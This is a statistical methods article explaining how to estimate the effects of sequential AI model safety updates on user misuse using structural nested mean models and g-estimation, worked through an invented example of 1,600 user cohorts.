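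Toxicity is also only a rough measure of misuse. Another detector, OpenAI's moderation tool, classified 88.5 percent of the toxic user messages as sexual, so the trend is weak evidence about fraud or malware. The series is hard to extend because a newer public release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, includes only conversations that were not flagged as toxic (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026).

### What a before-after comparison leaves open

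The Grok and WildChat comparisons have the same gap. Write Y₁(0) for misuse in the period before an update, Y₂(1) for misuse in the period after it, and Y₂(0) for what misuse would have been in that later period without the update. The observed change is then

Y₂(1) − Y₁(0) = [Y₂(1) − Y₂(0)] + [Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the update. The second is the change that would have happened without it, which a before-after comparison assumes is zero.

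This assumption is hard to believe on X, because the restrictions arrived at the height of a craze, and crazes fade without intervention. Developers generally act when misuse is unusually high, so misuse will often fall after an update even if the update does nothing. The daily figures also rise and fall when no new restriction is introduced. In the data of Fontana and colleagues, the abusive share was in the low single digits on most days, above 4 percent on several and slightly above 6 percent on one. An analyst who compared the wrong two days could find a large apparent effect in either direction.

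The usual remedy is to estimate Y₂(0) from misuse in the later period among a comparison group that did not get the update. This works for a single randomized update. With a sequence of updates, ordinary comparisons can fail even when each update has a comparison group and the developer has recorded everything that influenced its decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,600 cohorts and two updates, and each cohort can have either update, both or neither. The developer gives the first update to a randomly chosen half of the cohorts. It then measures probing in every cohort, and gives the second update to a random 75 percent of the cohorts with high probing and a random 25 percent of the others. At the end it measures each cohort's misuse rate.

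In the notation of Hernán and Robins, which counts from zero, A₀ is the first update, L₁ is the level of probing after that update (1 if high), A₁ is the second update, and Y is the misuse rate. The data below are invented.

| First update (A₀) | High probing (L₁) | Second update (A₁) | Cohorts | Average misuse rate (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
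| 0 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 34 |

The developer sees only this table. Behind it is an equation that the developer does not know:

Y = 30 + 40U − 6A₀ − 10A₁

In every cohort, the first update lowers the misuse rate by 6 and the second by 10. Users' hidden intent, U, is 1 in the half of the cohorts where many users mean harm and 0 in the rest. The developer assigned the first update by lot, so U = 1 is equally common in cohorts with and without it.

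Probing is high whenever U or A₀ is 1. Ill-intentioned users probe with or without the first update, and the update leads everyone else to test the new refusals, so the table has no row with the first update and low probing. Probing is a sign of bad intent or of the update, but it does not itself add to misuse, so it does not appear in the equation.

The rows follow from these rules. Of the 800 cohorts without the first update, the 400 with harmless users show low probing and the 400 with ill-intentioned users show high probing, so their rates without the second update are 30 and 70, respectively. With the first update, both kinds of cohort show high probing, so they share a row. Without the second update, half of them have a rate of 24 and half have a rate of 64, for an average of 44.

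The data have no chance variation and the misuse rates are exact, so any wrong answer comes from the way the analyst compares the cohorts.

### Ignoring probing

Take the 800 cohorts that did not get the first update, and compare those with and without the second.

With the second update: (100 × 20 + 300 × 60) / 400 = 50

Without it: (300 × 30 + 100 × 70) / 400 = 40

The second update appears to raise misuse by 10, but it lowers it by 10. The developer sent it mostly to cohorts with high probing, and in this half of the data those are the cohorts with ill-intentioned users. Such cohorts make up 75 percent of those that received the second update and 25 percent of those that didn't. Since bad intent adds 40 to the rate, this imbalance adds 40 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 20, which turns −10 into +10.

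This is ordinary confounding. It would lead a developer to withdraw an update that works, only because the developer had sent it where it was most needed. Pooling all 1,600 cohorts makes the confounding harder to see but doesn't remove it. The average is then 40.4 with the second update and 41.3 without it, so the update seems to do almost nothing.

Comparing cohorts with the same level of probing corrects the error. The second update then lowers the rate by 10 in all three possible comparisons in the table, from 30 to 20, from 70 to 60 and from 44 to 34. An analyst who sees this might reasonably hold probing fixed in the rest of the analysis too.

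### Holding probing fixed

Among cohorts with high probing that did not get the second update, the rate is 44 with the first update and 70 without it. Among those that did get the second update, the rates are 34 and 60. Both comparisons give a reduction of 26, more than four times the true reduction of 6.

The cause is post-treatment bias, since the first update changed how much users probed. Among high-probing cohorts, all of those without the update have ill-intentioned users, but only half of those with it do. The lottery had balanced intent between cohorts with and without the update, and selecting only high-probing cohorts undid that balance.

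Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the same mechanism with a civics class meant to get students to vote. Suppose a researcher looks only at students who report little interest in politics after the experiment. Those who took the class and are still uninterested are the hardest to persuade, while those who never took it include some whom the class would have made interested. Comparing the two groups can make the class seem to lower turnout even though it raises turnout overall.

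Their algebra carries over directly. When probing is held fixed, the apparent effect is the true effect plus the influence of the hidden variable times its imbalance between the groups:

−6 + 40 × (0.5 − 1) = −26

The second term is unrelated to the update's effect. If neither update had any effect, the first would still appear to lower misuse by 20.

Montgomery and colleagues stress that such a bias can go in any direction and be of any size. Here it makes the update look better than it is, but a different reaction from users would reverse it. Suppose the first update discouraged probing instead, so that probing was high only in ill-intentioned cohorts that did not get the update. Before any second update, low-probing cohorts without the first one would then all have harmless users and a rate of 30. Low-probing cohorts with it would be an even mix of harmless and ill-intentioned cohorts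 and average 44. The update would appear to raise misuse by 14, although its true effect would still be −6. An analyst who doesn't know how users reacted therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

More data would not help, because the imbalance is the same with 1.6 million cohorts as with 1,600. Nor would the usual checks on a regression raise an alarm. The equation

Y = 30 − 26A₀ + 40L₁ − 10A₁

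reproduces all six averages in the table exactly. It predicts misuse as well as anyone could from the recorded data, its coefficient for the second update is right, and its coefficient for the first is wrong by 20. Good prediction is no evidence that a coefficient measures an effect.

In studies of misuse, the mistake may be harder to spot than in this example, because each way of making it can look like good practice. An analyst makes it by dropping accounts that the developer banned after the release, studying only users who stayed active, controlling for the number of refusals, or dividing successes by attempts. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 of them conditioned on a variable that the treatment may have changed. In nine of those, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment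 had changed it. The main advantage of randomized experiments like these is that they make such adjustments unnecessary.

The standard advice is to adjust only for things measured before the treatment. In surveys, asking people questions beforehand may change how they respond to the treatment. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A developer who reads existing logs does not have that problem. But with a sequence of updates, the advice is contradictory, because L₁ comes after one update and before the other, as haematocrit came between doses in the dialysis patients. The advice therefore implies adjusting for L₁ when estimating the effect of the second update, but not the first.

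The conflict is clearest when the analyst estimates the combined effect of both updates, which is truly −16. If the analyst ignores probing, cohorts with both updates average 34 and those with neither average 40, an apparent effect of −6. If the analyst keeps only high-probing cohorts, the averages are 34 and 70, an apparent effect of −36.

Hernán and Robins call this situation treatment-confounder feedback. They illustrate it with 32,000 imaginary HIV patients and a treatment that has no effect. Without adjusting for immune cell counts, patients who were always treated score 13.3 points lower on a health measure than patients who were never treated. When patients with similar counts are compared, the always-treated score 8 points lower, both among those with high counts and among those with low ones, so no average of the two differences can give the correct answer of zero. Hernán and Robins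 also show that matching and regression fail for the same reason.

### Comparing by the first update alone

Since the developer assigned the first update at random, a simpler option is to compare cohorts with and without it, ignoring both probing and the second update. Cohorts with the first update average (200 × 44 + 600 × 34) / 800 = 36.5. Cohorts without it average 45, so the difference is −8.5.

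This is neither −6 nor an error. The first update made probing high everywhere it went, and the developer responded to high probing with the second update. As a result, 75 percent of the cohorts with the first update went on to get the second, compared with 50 percent of the others. The extra 25 points of coverage, at −10 each time, contribute −2.5:

−6 + (0.75 − 0.50) × (−10) = −8.5

So −8.5 is the effect of releasing the first update and then carrying on as this developer did. That is the right number for someone who wants to know what the decision to release the update achieved. Estimating it requires no adjustment, and the lottery prevents hidden intent from biasing it.

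But the −8.5 depends on the developer's rule for releasing the second update as well as on the first update itself. If the developer had given the second update to every high-probing cohort and only to those, coverage would have been 100 percent against 50 percent, and the same comparison would have given −11. If it had ignored probing, the comparison would have given −6. A team that treats −8.5 as a property of the first update alone will therefore make wrong predictions once it changes its release rule. If it adds −8.5 to the second update's −10, it will also count some of the benefit twice, getting −18.5 when the two updates together achieve −16.

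The effect of the first update alone is a separate question, because it supposes that no cohort gets the second update afterwards. The table contains enough information to estimate this effect by g-estimation.

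## The structural nested mean model of a sequence of updates

G-estimation estimates blips, so the analyst has to define the blip precisely before turning to the data. Number the decision times from zero. At time m, a cohort either receives an update (Aₘ = 1) or does not (Aₘ = 0). Hₘ is its history before that decision, and Yₖ is its misuse rate at some later time k. The blip of the update on misuse at time k is

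γₘₖ(h) = E[Yₖ(past, 1, none) − Yₖ(past, 0, none) | Hₘ = h, Aₘ = 1]

E means "the average of", and the part after the vertical bar specifies which cohorts to average over. Each pair of round brackets lists the updates the cohort already had, then this update (1 or 0), then no later updates. Among cohorts that had history h and received update m, the blip is the average difference between their misuse at time k with this update and without it, supposing that no later update follows in either case.

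Here "none" is the reference regime, meaning that no later updates are given. *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (Shahn, Dukes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, in which the reference regime can be any rule for later treatments, including one that responds to measurements along the way. In the previous section's example of 1,600 cohorts, the first update's blip is −6 if no update follows, but −11 if all high-probing cohorts and no others get the second update. Both numbers are correct, so a blip means little unless the analyst names the regime.

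"Mean" refers to the average in the formula. The model describes how an update shifts average misuse, but not whether it affects all cohorts a little or a few cohorts a lot. Vansteelandt and Joffe also describe structural nested distribution models, which cover the whole distribution of outcomes but need stronger assumptions. "Nested" refers to the groups over which the blips average. The first update's blip averages over all cohorts that received that update. The second update's blips average over smaller groups inside and outside that first group, such as the cohorts that received the first update, showed high probing, and then received the second.

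Because of the condition Aₘ = 1, a blip describes only cohorts that received the update. A developer may also want to apply it to cohorts that did not. According to *Optimal estimation of coarse structural nested mean models* (2021), doing so for HIV treatment requires a recorded history detailed enough to make treated and untreated patients comparable. The average effect is then the same in both groups, given the same history.

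### A model for two updates

The formula above is only a definition. It becomes a model when the analyst writes γ as an expression with a few unknown numbers, which has to equal zero for a cohort that did not get the update. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a simple example for two treatments:

Effect of the first update: β₁A₀

Effect of the second update: (β₂ + β₃A₀)A₁

The cohort described earlier would have a misuse rate of 60 with neither update, 45 with only the first, 50 with only the second and 40 with both. If these were averages over many cohorts, β₁ would be −15 and β₂ would be −10. The second update would lower misuse by 5 rather than 10 in cohorts that already had the first, so β₃ would be +5.

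Vansteelandt and Joffe add a traffic measurement and an outcome between the two treatments. Their model assumes each treatment has the same short-term effect, which suits repeated doses of one drug. The version below gives each update its own short-term effect. Y₁ is misuse in the month between the updates, Y₂ is misuse in the month after the second update, and L₁ is 1 if probing was high just before the second update.

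Effect of the first update on Y₁: ψ₁A₀

Effect of the first update on Y₂: ψ₂A₀

Effect of the second update on Y₂: (ψ₃ + ψ₄L₁ + ψ₅A₀)A₁

| Parameter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ | Immediate effect of the first update | −8 |
| ψ₂ | Carryover of the first update into the next month | +3 |
| ψ₃ | Immediate effect of the second update where probing was low and the first update absent | −10 |
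| ψ₄ | Change in the second update's effect where probing was high | −4 |
| ψ₅ | Change in the second update's effect where the cohort already had the first | +2 |

With these values, a cohort that gets both updates and shows high probing in between has 8 fewer cases per 100,000 in the first month. In the second month, the second update lowers misuse by 12 (−10 − 4 + 2) and the first raises it by 3, so misuse is 9 lower than it would have been with neither update.

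The carryover can be positive when users learn workarounds. The new refusals stop many users at first, but a month later they have found and shared phrasings that work better than anything they used before. If the workarounds only weakened the update's effect, the carryover would shrink from −8 towards zero. It becomes positive only if users become better at getting harmful help than they would have been with the old model. If the workarounds also get past the developer's detector, the misuse data would not show this.

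The carryover is defined as if the second update never came. If the second update closes the workarounds, the improvement therefore makes ψ₅ negative and leaves ψ₂ at +3. A positive ψ₅, as in the table, could mean that the first update had already stopped the easiest cases, so the second had less misuse left to prevent.

The parameter ψ₄ measures how the second update's effect differs between high-probing cohorts and other cohorts, not the effect of probing on misuse. A value of −4 would support sending the update to high-probing cohorts first. But the cohorts may differ in many ways besides probing, so this value would not show that provoking more probing makes the update work better.

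In the example of 1,600 cohorts, ψ₂ is −6, ψ₃ is −10, and ψ₄ and ψ₅ are zero. The developer measured misuse only at the end, so ψ₁ has no value. Three histories occur before the second update, just enough to separate ψ₃, ψ₄ and ψ₅. A sixth parameter, for cohorts with both the first update and high probing, could not be estimated separately, because no cohort had the first update and low probing.

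With more periods, the carryover can be plotted as a curve over time. Shahn and colleagues estimated such a curve for the effect of local floods in the United States on how many people buy flood insurance. The blip compares one last flood with no further floods, given the county's flood history. Take-up jumped after a flood and then fell steeply over the following years. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed most of the fall to residents forgetting the flood, and less to people moving away. Misuse after an update could follow a similar curve because the same users adapt or because new users replace them. The curve alone does not distinguish between these two explanations.

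### Differences or ratios

The blips so far are differences. A multiplicative model uses ratios instead, so an update might multiply misuse by 0.8 rather than subtract 10 cases per 100,000.

Ratios often suit rare events better than differences do. Suppose misuse is 5 per 100,000 in one cohort and 200 in another. An update can't lower misuse by 10 in the first cohort, but it can lower it by a fifth in both, to 4 and 160. In *Congenial Causal Inference with Binary Structural Nested Mean Models*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2017) prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplicative blips don't restrict one another the way additive blips do. Each additive blip can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but their sum must also stay in that range.

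When effects are multiplicative, we remove them by dividing instead of subtracting. If a cohort's misuse rate is 30 after one update that multiplied misuse by 0.8 and another that multiplied it by 0.75, its average without them would have been 30 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 50. Months with no detected cases are not a problem because the model uses ratios of averages, not the logarithm of a single cohort's count.

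Ratios are also less affected by an imperfect detector. If the detector catches the same share of misuse with and without the update and raises no false alarms, the cases it misses shrink the difference in measured misuse but don't change the ratio.

The choice between an additive and a multiplicative model also affects the other parameters. In the example of 1,600 cohorts, the second update always lowers misuse by 10, but the ratios are 0.67 (from 30 to 20), 0.86 (from 70 to 60) and 0.77 (from 44 to 34). An additive model describes this effect with one parameter, while a multiplicative model would need more. If the update had instead cut misuse by a fifth everywhere, the additive model would need the extra parameters. Whether an update "works better where probing is high" can therefore depend on whether its effect is measured as a difference or a ratio.

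The logit scale is awkward here for several reasons, though many analysts would use a logistic model for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an account had any misuse this month. A logistic model compares odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The logit is the logarithm of the odds.

When effects are measured as differences or ratios, the analyst can remove an update's effect directly from each observed outcome. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that on the logit scale, removing the effects of two treatments also requires a model of average outcomes and a model of how traffic and the second treatment depend on the first. The logit scale therefore loses one advantage of structural nested models, that of not having to model traffic. Wang and colleagues add that the logistic version can give an incorrect estimate even in a randomized trial.

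Odds ratios are also hard to average. Suppose a change raises the probability of an event from 20 to 50 percent in one group and from 50 to 80 percent in another of the same size. The odds ratio is 4 in each group. Overall, the probability rises from 35 to 65 percent, an odds ratio of about 3.4, even without confounding. Misuse is usually so rare that odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the logit scale adds these difficulties with hardly any benefit over ratios of probabilities.

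### The cost of flexibility

Suppose a developer releases six updates, one a month, and measures misuse after each. The first update can affect six months of misuse, the second five, and so on, so a model with one effect for each update and later month has

6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21

parameters. Letting each effect depend on whether probing was high doubles this to 42. A model with no restrictions would need a separate effect for every possible history. With yes-or-no updates and a yes-or-no measure of probing before each one, that makes 2,730 effects on the final month's misuse alone, probably more than the developer has cohorts.

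Shahn and colleagues used a flexible model to study the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with data on more than 3,000 counties. The model has a separate parameter for each combination of expansion year and outcome year, plus one for population and one for unemployment. They estimated that expansion reduced the share of people without insurance more where unemployment was higher.

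The alternative is pooling, which means using the same parameters for several treatments. *Doubly Robust Goodness-of-Fit Test of Coarse Structural Nested Mean Models* (2015) describes the effect of starting HIV treatment in month m on the immune cell count in month k with only two parameters:

(ψ₁ + ψ₂m)(k − m)

This model assumes that the benefit grows by the same amount every month on treatment, and that each month of delay in starting treatment changes that amount by ψ₂. It also assumes that the effect is the same for all patients who start in the same month. The paper notes that this may be false, for instance because men and women may respond differently.

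Such assumptions are easier to defend for a drug, whose tablets are the same from month to month, than for safety-training updates. One update may target fraud and the next malware, and each starts from a model that the last one changed. Estimating a single pooled effect for all six updates would require assuming that these differences don't matter for misuse.

If the updates' effects differ, the pooled estimate is an average of them, but perhaps not the average the developer expects. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that when a treatment's effect varies between groups, g-estimation gives most weight to the groups that carry the most information about it, and the same happens across updates. Suppose half the cohorts received an update that lowered misuse by 10, and 95 percent received another that lowered it by 2. The plain average is −6. If release was unrelated to history and neither update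 had any carryover, the weights would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the pooled estimate would be about −8.7. It is closer to the effect of the update that nearer to half the cohorts received, whether that effect is large or small.

Partial pooling requires a weaker assumption. Each update can have its own immediate effect, as long as all the effects fade at the same rate, so the model needs seven parameters instead of 21. The model could also treat updates as doses of different sizes, measured for example by how much each one reduced harmful responses on a fixed set of test prompts. This assumes that test results carry over to real use in a constant proportion. OpenAI's October 2025 update gives some reason to doubt that, since it reduced failures more on the company's mental health tests than in real conversations.

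A model that is too simple can get the effects wrong. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) states that the formula for the blip must correctly describe how the effect depends on history. When no update has any effect, every version of the model meets this requirement with its parameters at zero. Pooling can therefore distort the size of real effects, but it does not create effects when no update has any.

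### Coding versions that build on one another

The example of 1,600 cohorts assumed that a developer can give a cohort the second update without the first. But developers usually train each version from the one before, so a cohort that skips version 1 and later moves to version 2 gets the results of both rounds of training. There may be no deployable model that has only the second update.

The blips are still valid in this case. Each one keeps the earlier updates as they were and removes the later ones, so for a cohort that received both, the blips compare version 2 with version 1 and version 1 with the original model. But skipping can mislead an analyst who codes each release as 1 or 0. Suppose the second update in the example had included the first. Misuse would then fall by 16 when the second update reached cohorts that had skipped the first, and by 10 in the others. The model would give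 ψ₅ = +6 even though the two updates don't interact, because the cohorts that skipped the first would have received the training from both updates at once. The analyst could misread this as the first update weakening the second.

The meaning of "no later updates" also depends on how the analyst codes the versions. The table shows four possibilities and, for each, the first update's blip in the example of 1,600 cohorts.

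| What the analyst records | Reference regime | Comparison for the first update | Blip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release | No further releases | First update stays and nothing follows, or no update ever | −6 |
| Only the first adoption | Never adopt | First update and whatever followed it, or no update ever | −13.5 |
| Version in use | Keep the current version | Move to version 1 and stay there, or stay on the original | −6 |
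| Version in use | Original version | One period on version 1, then back to the original, or always the original | Unknown |

Shahn and colleagues used the first-adoption coding for Medicaid, where the treatment equals 1 only in the year a state expands the programme. Others call the resulting model a coarse structural nested mean model. *How estimating nuisance parameters can reduce the variance* (2021) explains, for HIV treatment, that such a model measures the effect of starting treatment whether or not the patient continues, much like comparing patients by their original assignment in a randomized trial.

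This coding compares everything that happened after adoption with no update at all, so it never needs a version that doesn't exist. In the example, cohorts that received the first update averaged 36.5 and would have averaged 50 with neither update, a difference of −13.5. This is a larger reduction than the −8.5 from comparing cohorts with and without the first update, because half the cohorts without it later received the second. However, the −13.5 also includes the effects of later updates, so a developer could use it to judge the whole programme but not to decide which update was worth its side effects.

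Under the rule "keep the current version", the treatment is the version a cohort is running, and the blip measures the effect of moving to another version and staying there. This suits cumulative updates well because the moves from the original to version 1, from version 1 to version 2, and from the original directly to version 2 can each have a different effect. Shahn and colleagues used this rule to study how lasting temperature changes affect crop profits in counties with different starting climates, and let the effect depend on both the old and new levels. The same increase in warmth raised estimated profits ten years later about four times as much in the warmest starting group as in the coolest, although the estimate for the coolest was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

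The last row of the table is easy to misread. If a 1 means "this cohort ran the updated model this month", then a zero in every later month means that the developer rolled back the update, and the blip measures the effect that remains after the rollback. That effect may be interesting, for example if users who gave up don't return, but we can estimate it only if some cohorts went back to the old model.

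### When one label covers several changes

Release notes may list "update 3" as a single event even though the developer retrained the model, installed a new output filter and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. These changes can be treated as one update only if consistency holds, meaning that a cohort's observed misuse equals its potential outcome under the updates it received. The potential outcome under "update 3" has a definite value only if "update 3" is clearly defined.

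Epidemiologists often face this problem. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers continue for months, some stop early, some add formula milk, and some use a bottle, so infants may gain different amounts of weight under the same label. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency holds as long as the differences between versions don't meaningfully change the effect.

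If every updated cohort gets the same package, consistency is plausible, but the blip measures the effect of the whole package, so the analyst cannot attribute it to the retraining alone. If cohorts get different packages, the blip is an average over a particular mix. Suppose retraining alone lowers misuse by 4, the filter lowers it by another 8, and 60 percent of updated cohorts get the filter. The average effect is −4 + 0.6 × (−8) = −8.8. A team that expects −8.8 from the same retraining in a new region without the filter will get −4. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) discusses this difficulty in using an effect from one population to guide decisions in another, with "prevention of obesity" as an example.

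An average over versions can still be useful. VanderWeele and Hernán give conditions under which analysts can estimate the overall effect, and the effect among those treated, when a treatment has several versions. A blip has a further advantage because it concerns only cohorts that received the update. Their misuse with the update is recorded, so the analyst has to infer only what it would have been without the update. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* makes this point about liver transplants, where donated livers differ in quality but there is only one way not to receive a transplant. The argument applies only partly to AI models, because a developer may keep adjusting the old model's filters while some cohorts still use it, and then "no update" also has several versions.

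Where the parts of a package vary, the analyst can record them as separate treatments. Granger, Davies and Keogh (2024), in *Investigating the causal effects of multiple treatments using longitudinal data*, do this for two inhaled drugs for cystic fibrosis. With R for retraining and F for the new filter, their model becomes

Effect of the package: φ₁R + φ₂F + φ₃RF

where φ₃ is whatever the two changes do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. To estimate all three numbers without further assumptions, the developer needs some cohorts with only the retraining, some with only the filter, some with both and some with neither. If it always releases the two together, the data contain only the sum φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃.

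### Removing later updates and holding traffic fixed

A blip removes later updates but lets traffic respond. If refusals discourage casual users and they leave, the misuse they would have committed counts towards the blip. A developer may want to know how much of a reduction came from refusals, with the same people making the same attempts, and how much from deterrence. That calls for a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of a treatment when some later variable is set to the same value for everyone. For the first update, with probing set to a level l, it is

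E[Y(1, l) − Y(0, l)]

*The role of post intercurrent event data* (2025) uses a model of this form for clinical trials in which an event partway through complicates the comparison. In the model's simplest version, the treatment has the same effect whatever the value of the later variable.

Vansteelandt and Joffe point out that a blip is a controlled direct effect with all later treatments set to zero. The mathematics is the same, but removing later updates is much easier than fixing traffic because the developer controls updates but not users' probing. The developer also controls other decisions that can be handled this way. Shahn and colleagues show how to define the effect of expanding Medicaid without increasing the minimum wage, since states that did one were more likely to do the other. A developer could similarly define the effect of an update without the wave of account bans that often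 came with it.

To estimate an effect with probing held fixed, the analyst needs a record of everything that influences both probing and misuse, including users' intent. Comparing cohorts that happen to have the same level of probing is not enough. In the example of 1,600 cohorts, that comparison gave −26 for the first update, but the update's effect would be −6 whatever level probing was set to.

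The update's direct effect can also depend on the chosen level of probing. With no probing, the new model may have nothing to refuse, so the update would have no direct effect, but with heavy probing the same update might prevent many cases of misuse. Vansteelandt and Joffe warn that a direct effect of zero at one level of the later variable doesn't imply zero at the others.

Replaying recorded conversations offers a way around the missing data on intent. Write T₀ for the traffic a cohort would have without the update and T₁ for its traffic with it. The update's total effect on misuse then splits into two parts:

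Y(1, T₁) − Y(0, T₀) = [Y(1, T₀) − Y(0, T₀)] + [Y(1, T₁) − Y(1, T₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of refusals on unchanged traffic. Vansteelandt and Joffe call this a natural direct effect, because each cohort keeps the traffic it would have had without the update instead of one level the analyst sets for all cohorts. The second bracket is the effect of users' reactions. Observational data never contain Y(1, T₀), the new model's misuse on the old model's traffic, but a developer can approximate it by running the new model on conversations from cohorts that still have the old one.

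Suppose the replay shows a reduction of 12 cases per 100,000 conversations and the blip is −20. Users' reactions then account for the other 8, perhaps because some gave up. If the blip is only −5, their reactions cancelled 7 of the 12, and workarounds become the more likely explanation. The subtraction is only as accurate as the replay, because an analyst would mistake any difference between the replay and the real product for a reaction by users.

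## G-estimation, step by step

G-estimation starts with the last update and works backwards. The analyst estimates the last update's effect, subtracts it from observed misuse, and uses the remainder to estimate the effect of the update before it. Subtracting modelled effects is called blipping down.

### Sequential exchangeability

At each step, the analyst compares cohorts that received an update with cohorts that did not. The comparison is fair if, among cohorts with the same recorded history, the update decision is unrelated to the misuse they would show without the update. This assumption is called sequential exchangeability. In the notation of the previous section, it requires that at every decision time m,

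Aₘ is independent of Yₖ(past, 0, none), given Hₘ

Here Yₖ(past, 0, none) is a cohort's misuse at time k if it keeps its earlier updates but gets neither this update nor any later one.

The example of 1,600 cohorts meets this condition. The developer assigned the first update at random, and the chance of getting the second depended only on probing. Cohorts with the second update have more ill-intentioned users overall, but not among cohorts with the same first update and the same level of probing.

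The condition concerns only what misuse would have been without the update, so it is weaker than the version many studies assume. Vansteelandt and Joffe suggest that the difference could matter when people choose a treatment because they expect to benefit from it. A developer might likewise send an update to the cohorts where it expects the largest reduction in misuse. The condition can still hold if, without the update, those cohorts would have had the same misuse as similar cohorts that didn't receive it. The analyst can then estimate the blip, which concerns only cohorts that received the update, but can't assume that the others would have benefited as much.

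Assigning updates by lottery guarantees sequential exchangeability, but without a lottery the analyst cannot confirm it from the data. The analyst also needs positivity, meaning that cohorts with the same history could have either received the update or not.

### Solving the example backwards

The first step estimates the effect of the second update among cohorts with the same first update (A₀) and the same probing (L₁). This effect is −10 in all three such groups, as the earlier comparison showed.

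We can also find this number by trial and error. Suppose we guess that the effect is −4. Blipping down then means adding 4 to the misuse of every cohort that had the second update. Among cohorts with no first update and low probing, this raises misuse from 20 to 24 in those that had the second update, compared with 30 in those that did not. The two groups still differ, so the guessed reduction is too small. A guess of −15 raises misuse to 35, so that reduction is too large. Only −10 makes the two groups equal, as sequential exchangeability implies they should be once the effect is removed.

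The next step is to add 10 back to every cohort that had the second update.

| First update | Probing | Second update | Cohorts | Observed misuse | After blipping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | No | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| No | Low | Yes | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| No | High | No | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| No | High | Yes | 300 | 60 | 70 |
| Yes | High | No | 200 | 44 | 44 |
| Yes | High | Yes | 600 | 34 | 44 |

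The last column estimates what each kind of cohort would have averaged without the second update. The 800 cohorts without the first update average (400 × 30 + 400 × 70) / 800 = 50, and the 800 cohorts with it average 44. The estimated effect of the first update is therefore 44 − 50 = −6, which is correct. The earlier comparisons gave −26 and −8.5.

The analyst held probing fixed only in the first step, because probing came before the second update but after the first. Holding it fixed in the last step as well would compare 44 with 70 and bring back the error of −26.

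High probing led to more second updates, which lowered misuse, but blipping down removed that reduction from the last column. The analyst can therefore safely ignore probing in the last step. If the developer had also looked at probing before the first update, the analyst would hold that earlier measurement fixed when estimating the first update's effect. At each step, the analyst adjusts only for the history before that decision.

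### The estimating equation

Comparing groups by hand stops working when histories are long, because soon hardly any two cohorts have the same one. G-estimation then relies on two predictions from history. For each update, let

- pₘ be the predicted probability that the cohort gets update m,
- Uₘ be the cohort's misuse after blipping down update m and all later updates,
- uₘ be the predicted mean of Uₘ.

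The estimates are the effect sizes for which

(Aₘ − pₘ) × (Uₘ − uₘ) averages zero over all cohorts

The first bracket is the part of the update decision that history does not explain, and the second is the corresponding part of blipped-down misuse. The two are unrelated if the analyst has subtracted the right effects.

One such equation per update is enough when each update has one unknown effect. If the blip also depends on a variable such as probing, the analyst needs more equations. Vansteelandt and Joffe's general version provides them by replacing Aₘ with any function of the update and the history, minus that function's predicted mean. For example, using both A₁ and L₁A₁ gives two equations for the second update, enough to estimate separate effects for low-probing and high-probing cohorts.

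If we set the predicted mean uₘ to zero for now, the equation gives the effect ψ of the second update as the sum of (A₁ − p₁)Y divided by the sum of (A₁ − p₁)A₁.

| Group | Probability of second update | Sum of (A₁ − p₁)Y | Sum of (A₁ − p₁)A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first update, low probing | 0.25 | −750 | 75 |
| No first update, high probing | 0.75 | −750 | 75 |
| First update, high probing | 0.75 | −1,500 | 150 |
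| Total | | −3,000 | 300 |

The result is −3,000 / 300 = −10. For the first update, the probability is 0.5 for every cohort. The same calculation with blipped-down misuse gives −2,400 / 400 = −6.

*Living forwards or understanding backwards?* (Liang, Türkmen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that needs only ordinary regression, applied to patients who take their medication with varying regularity. The analyst regresses the final outcome on the last treatment and the history before it, and takes the treatment's coefficient as its effect. After subtracting that effect from the outcome, the analyst regresses the remainder on the previous treatment and its history, and continues back to the first treatment. The analyst can instead solve all the equations together, which also shows how the errors in the different estimates are related.

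### Double robustness

A predicted mean of zero is far too low when misuse is between 20 and 70, but the calculation still gave −10 because the update probabilities were correct.

The method also works when the predictions are correct but the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the analyst overlooks the role of probing and gives every cohort the overall probability of 0.625, but correctly predicts blipped-down misuse as 30, 70 and 44 in the three groups. With an effect of −10, blipped-down misuse equals its prediction in every cohort, so the second bracket is zero and the wrong probabilities don't affect the estimate. If the analyst gets both wrong, using 0.625 and a predicted mean of zero, the estimate is −0.9, the same misleading result as comparing all cohorts with and without the second update.

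The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it approaches the true effect as the amount of data grows if either the model for the update probabilities or the model for blipped-down misuse is correct. The analyst does not need to know which one is correct. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that this property holds for effects measured as differences or ratios.

A developer will often know more about the probabilities, because it made the release decisions and may have written down the rule for them. Misuse is harder to predict, and the models for different steps can be incompatible because they all describe the same final outcome. Predicting misuse well is still worthwhile because it removes variation and so makes the estimates more precise.

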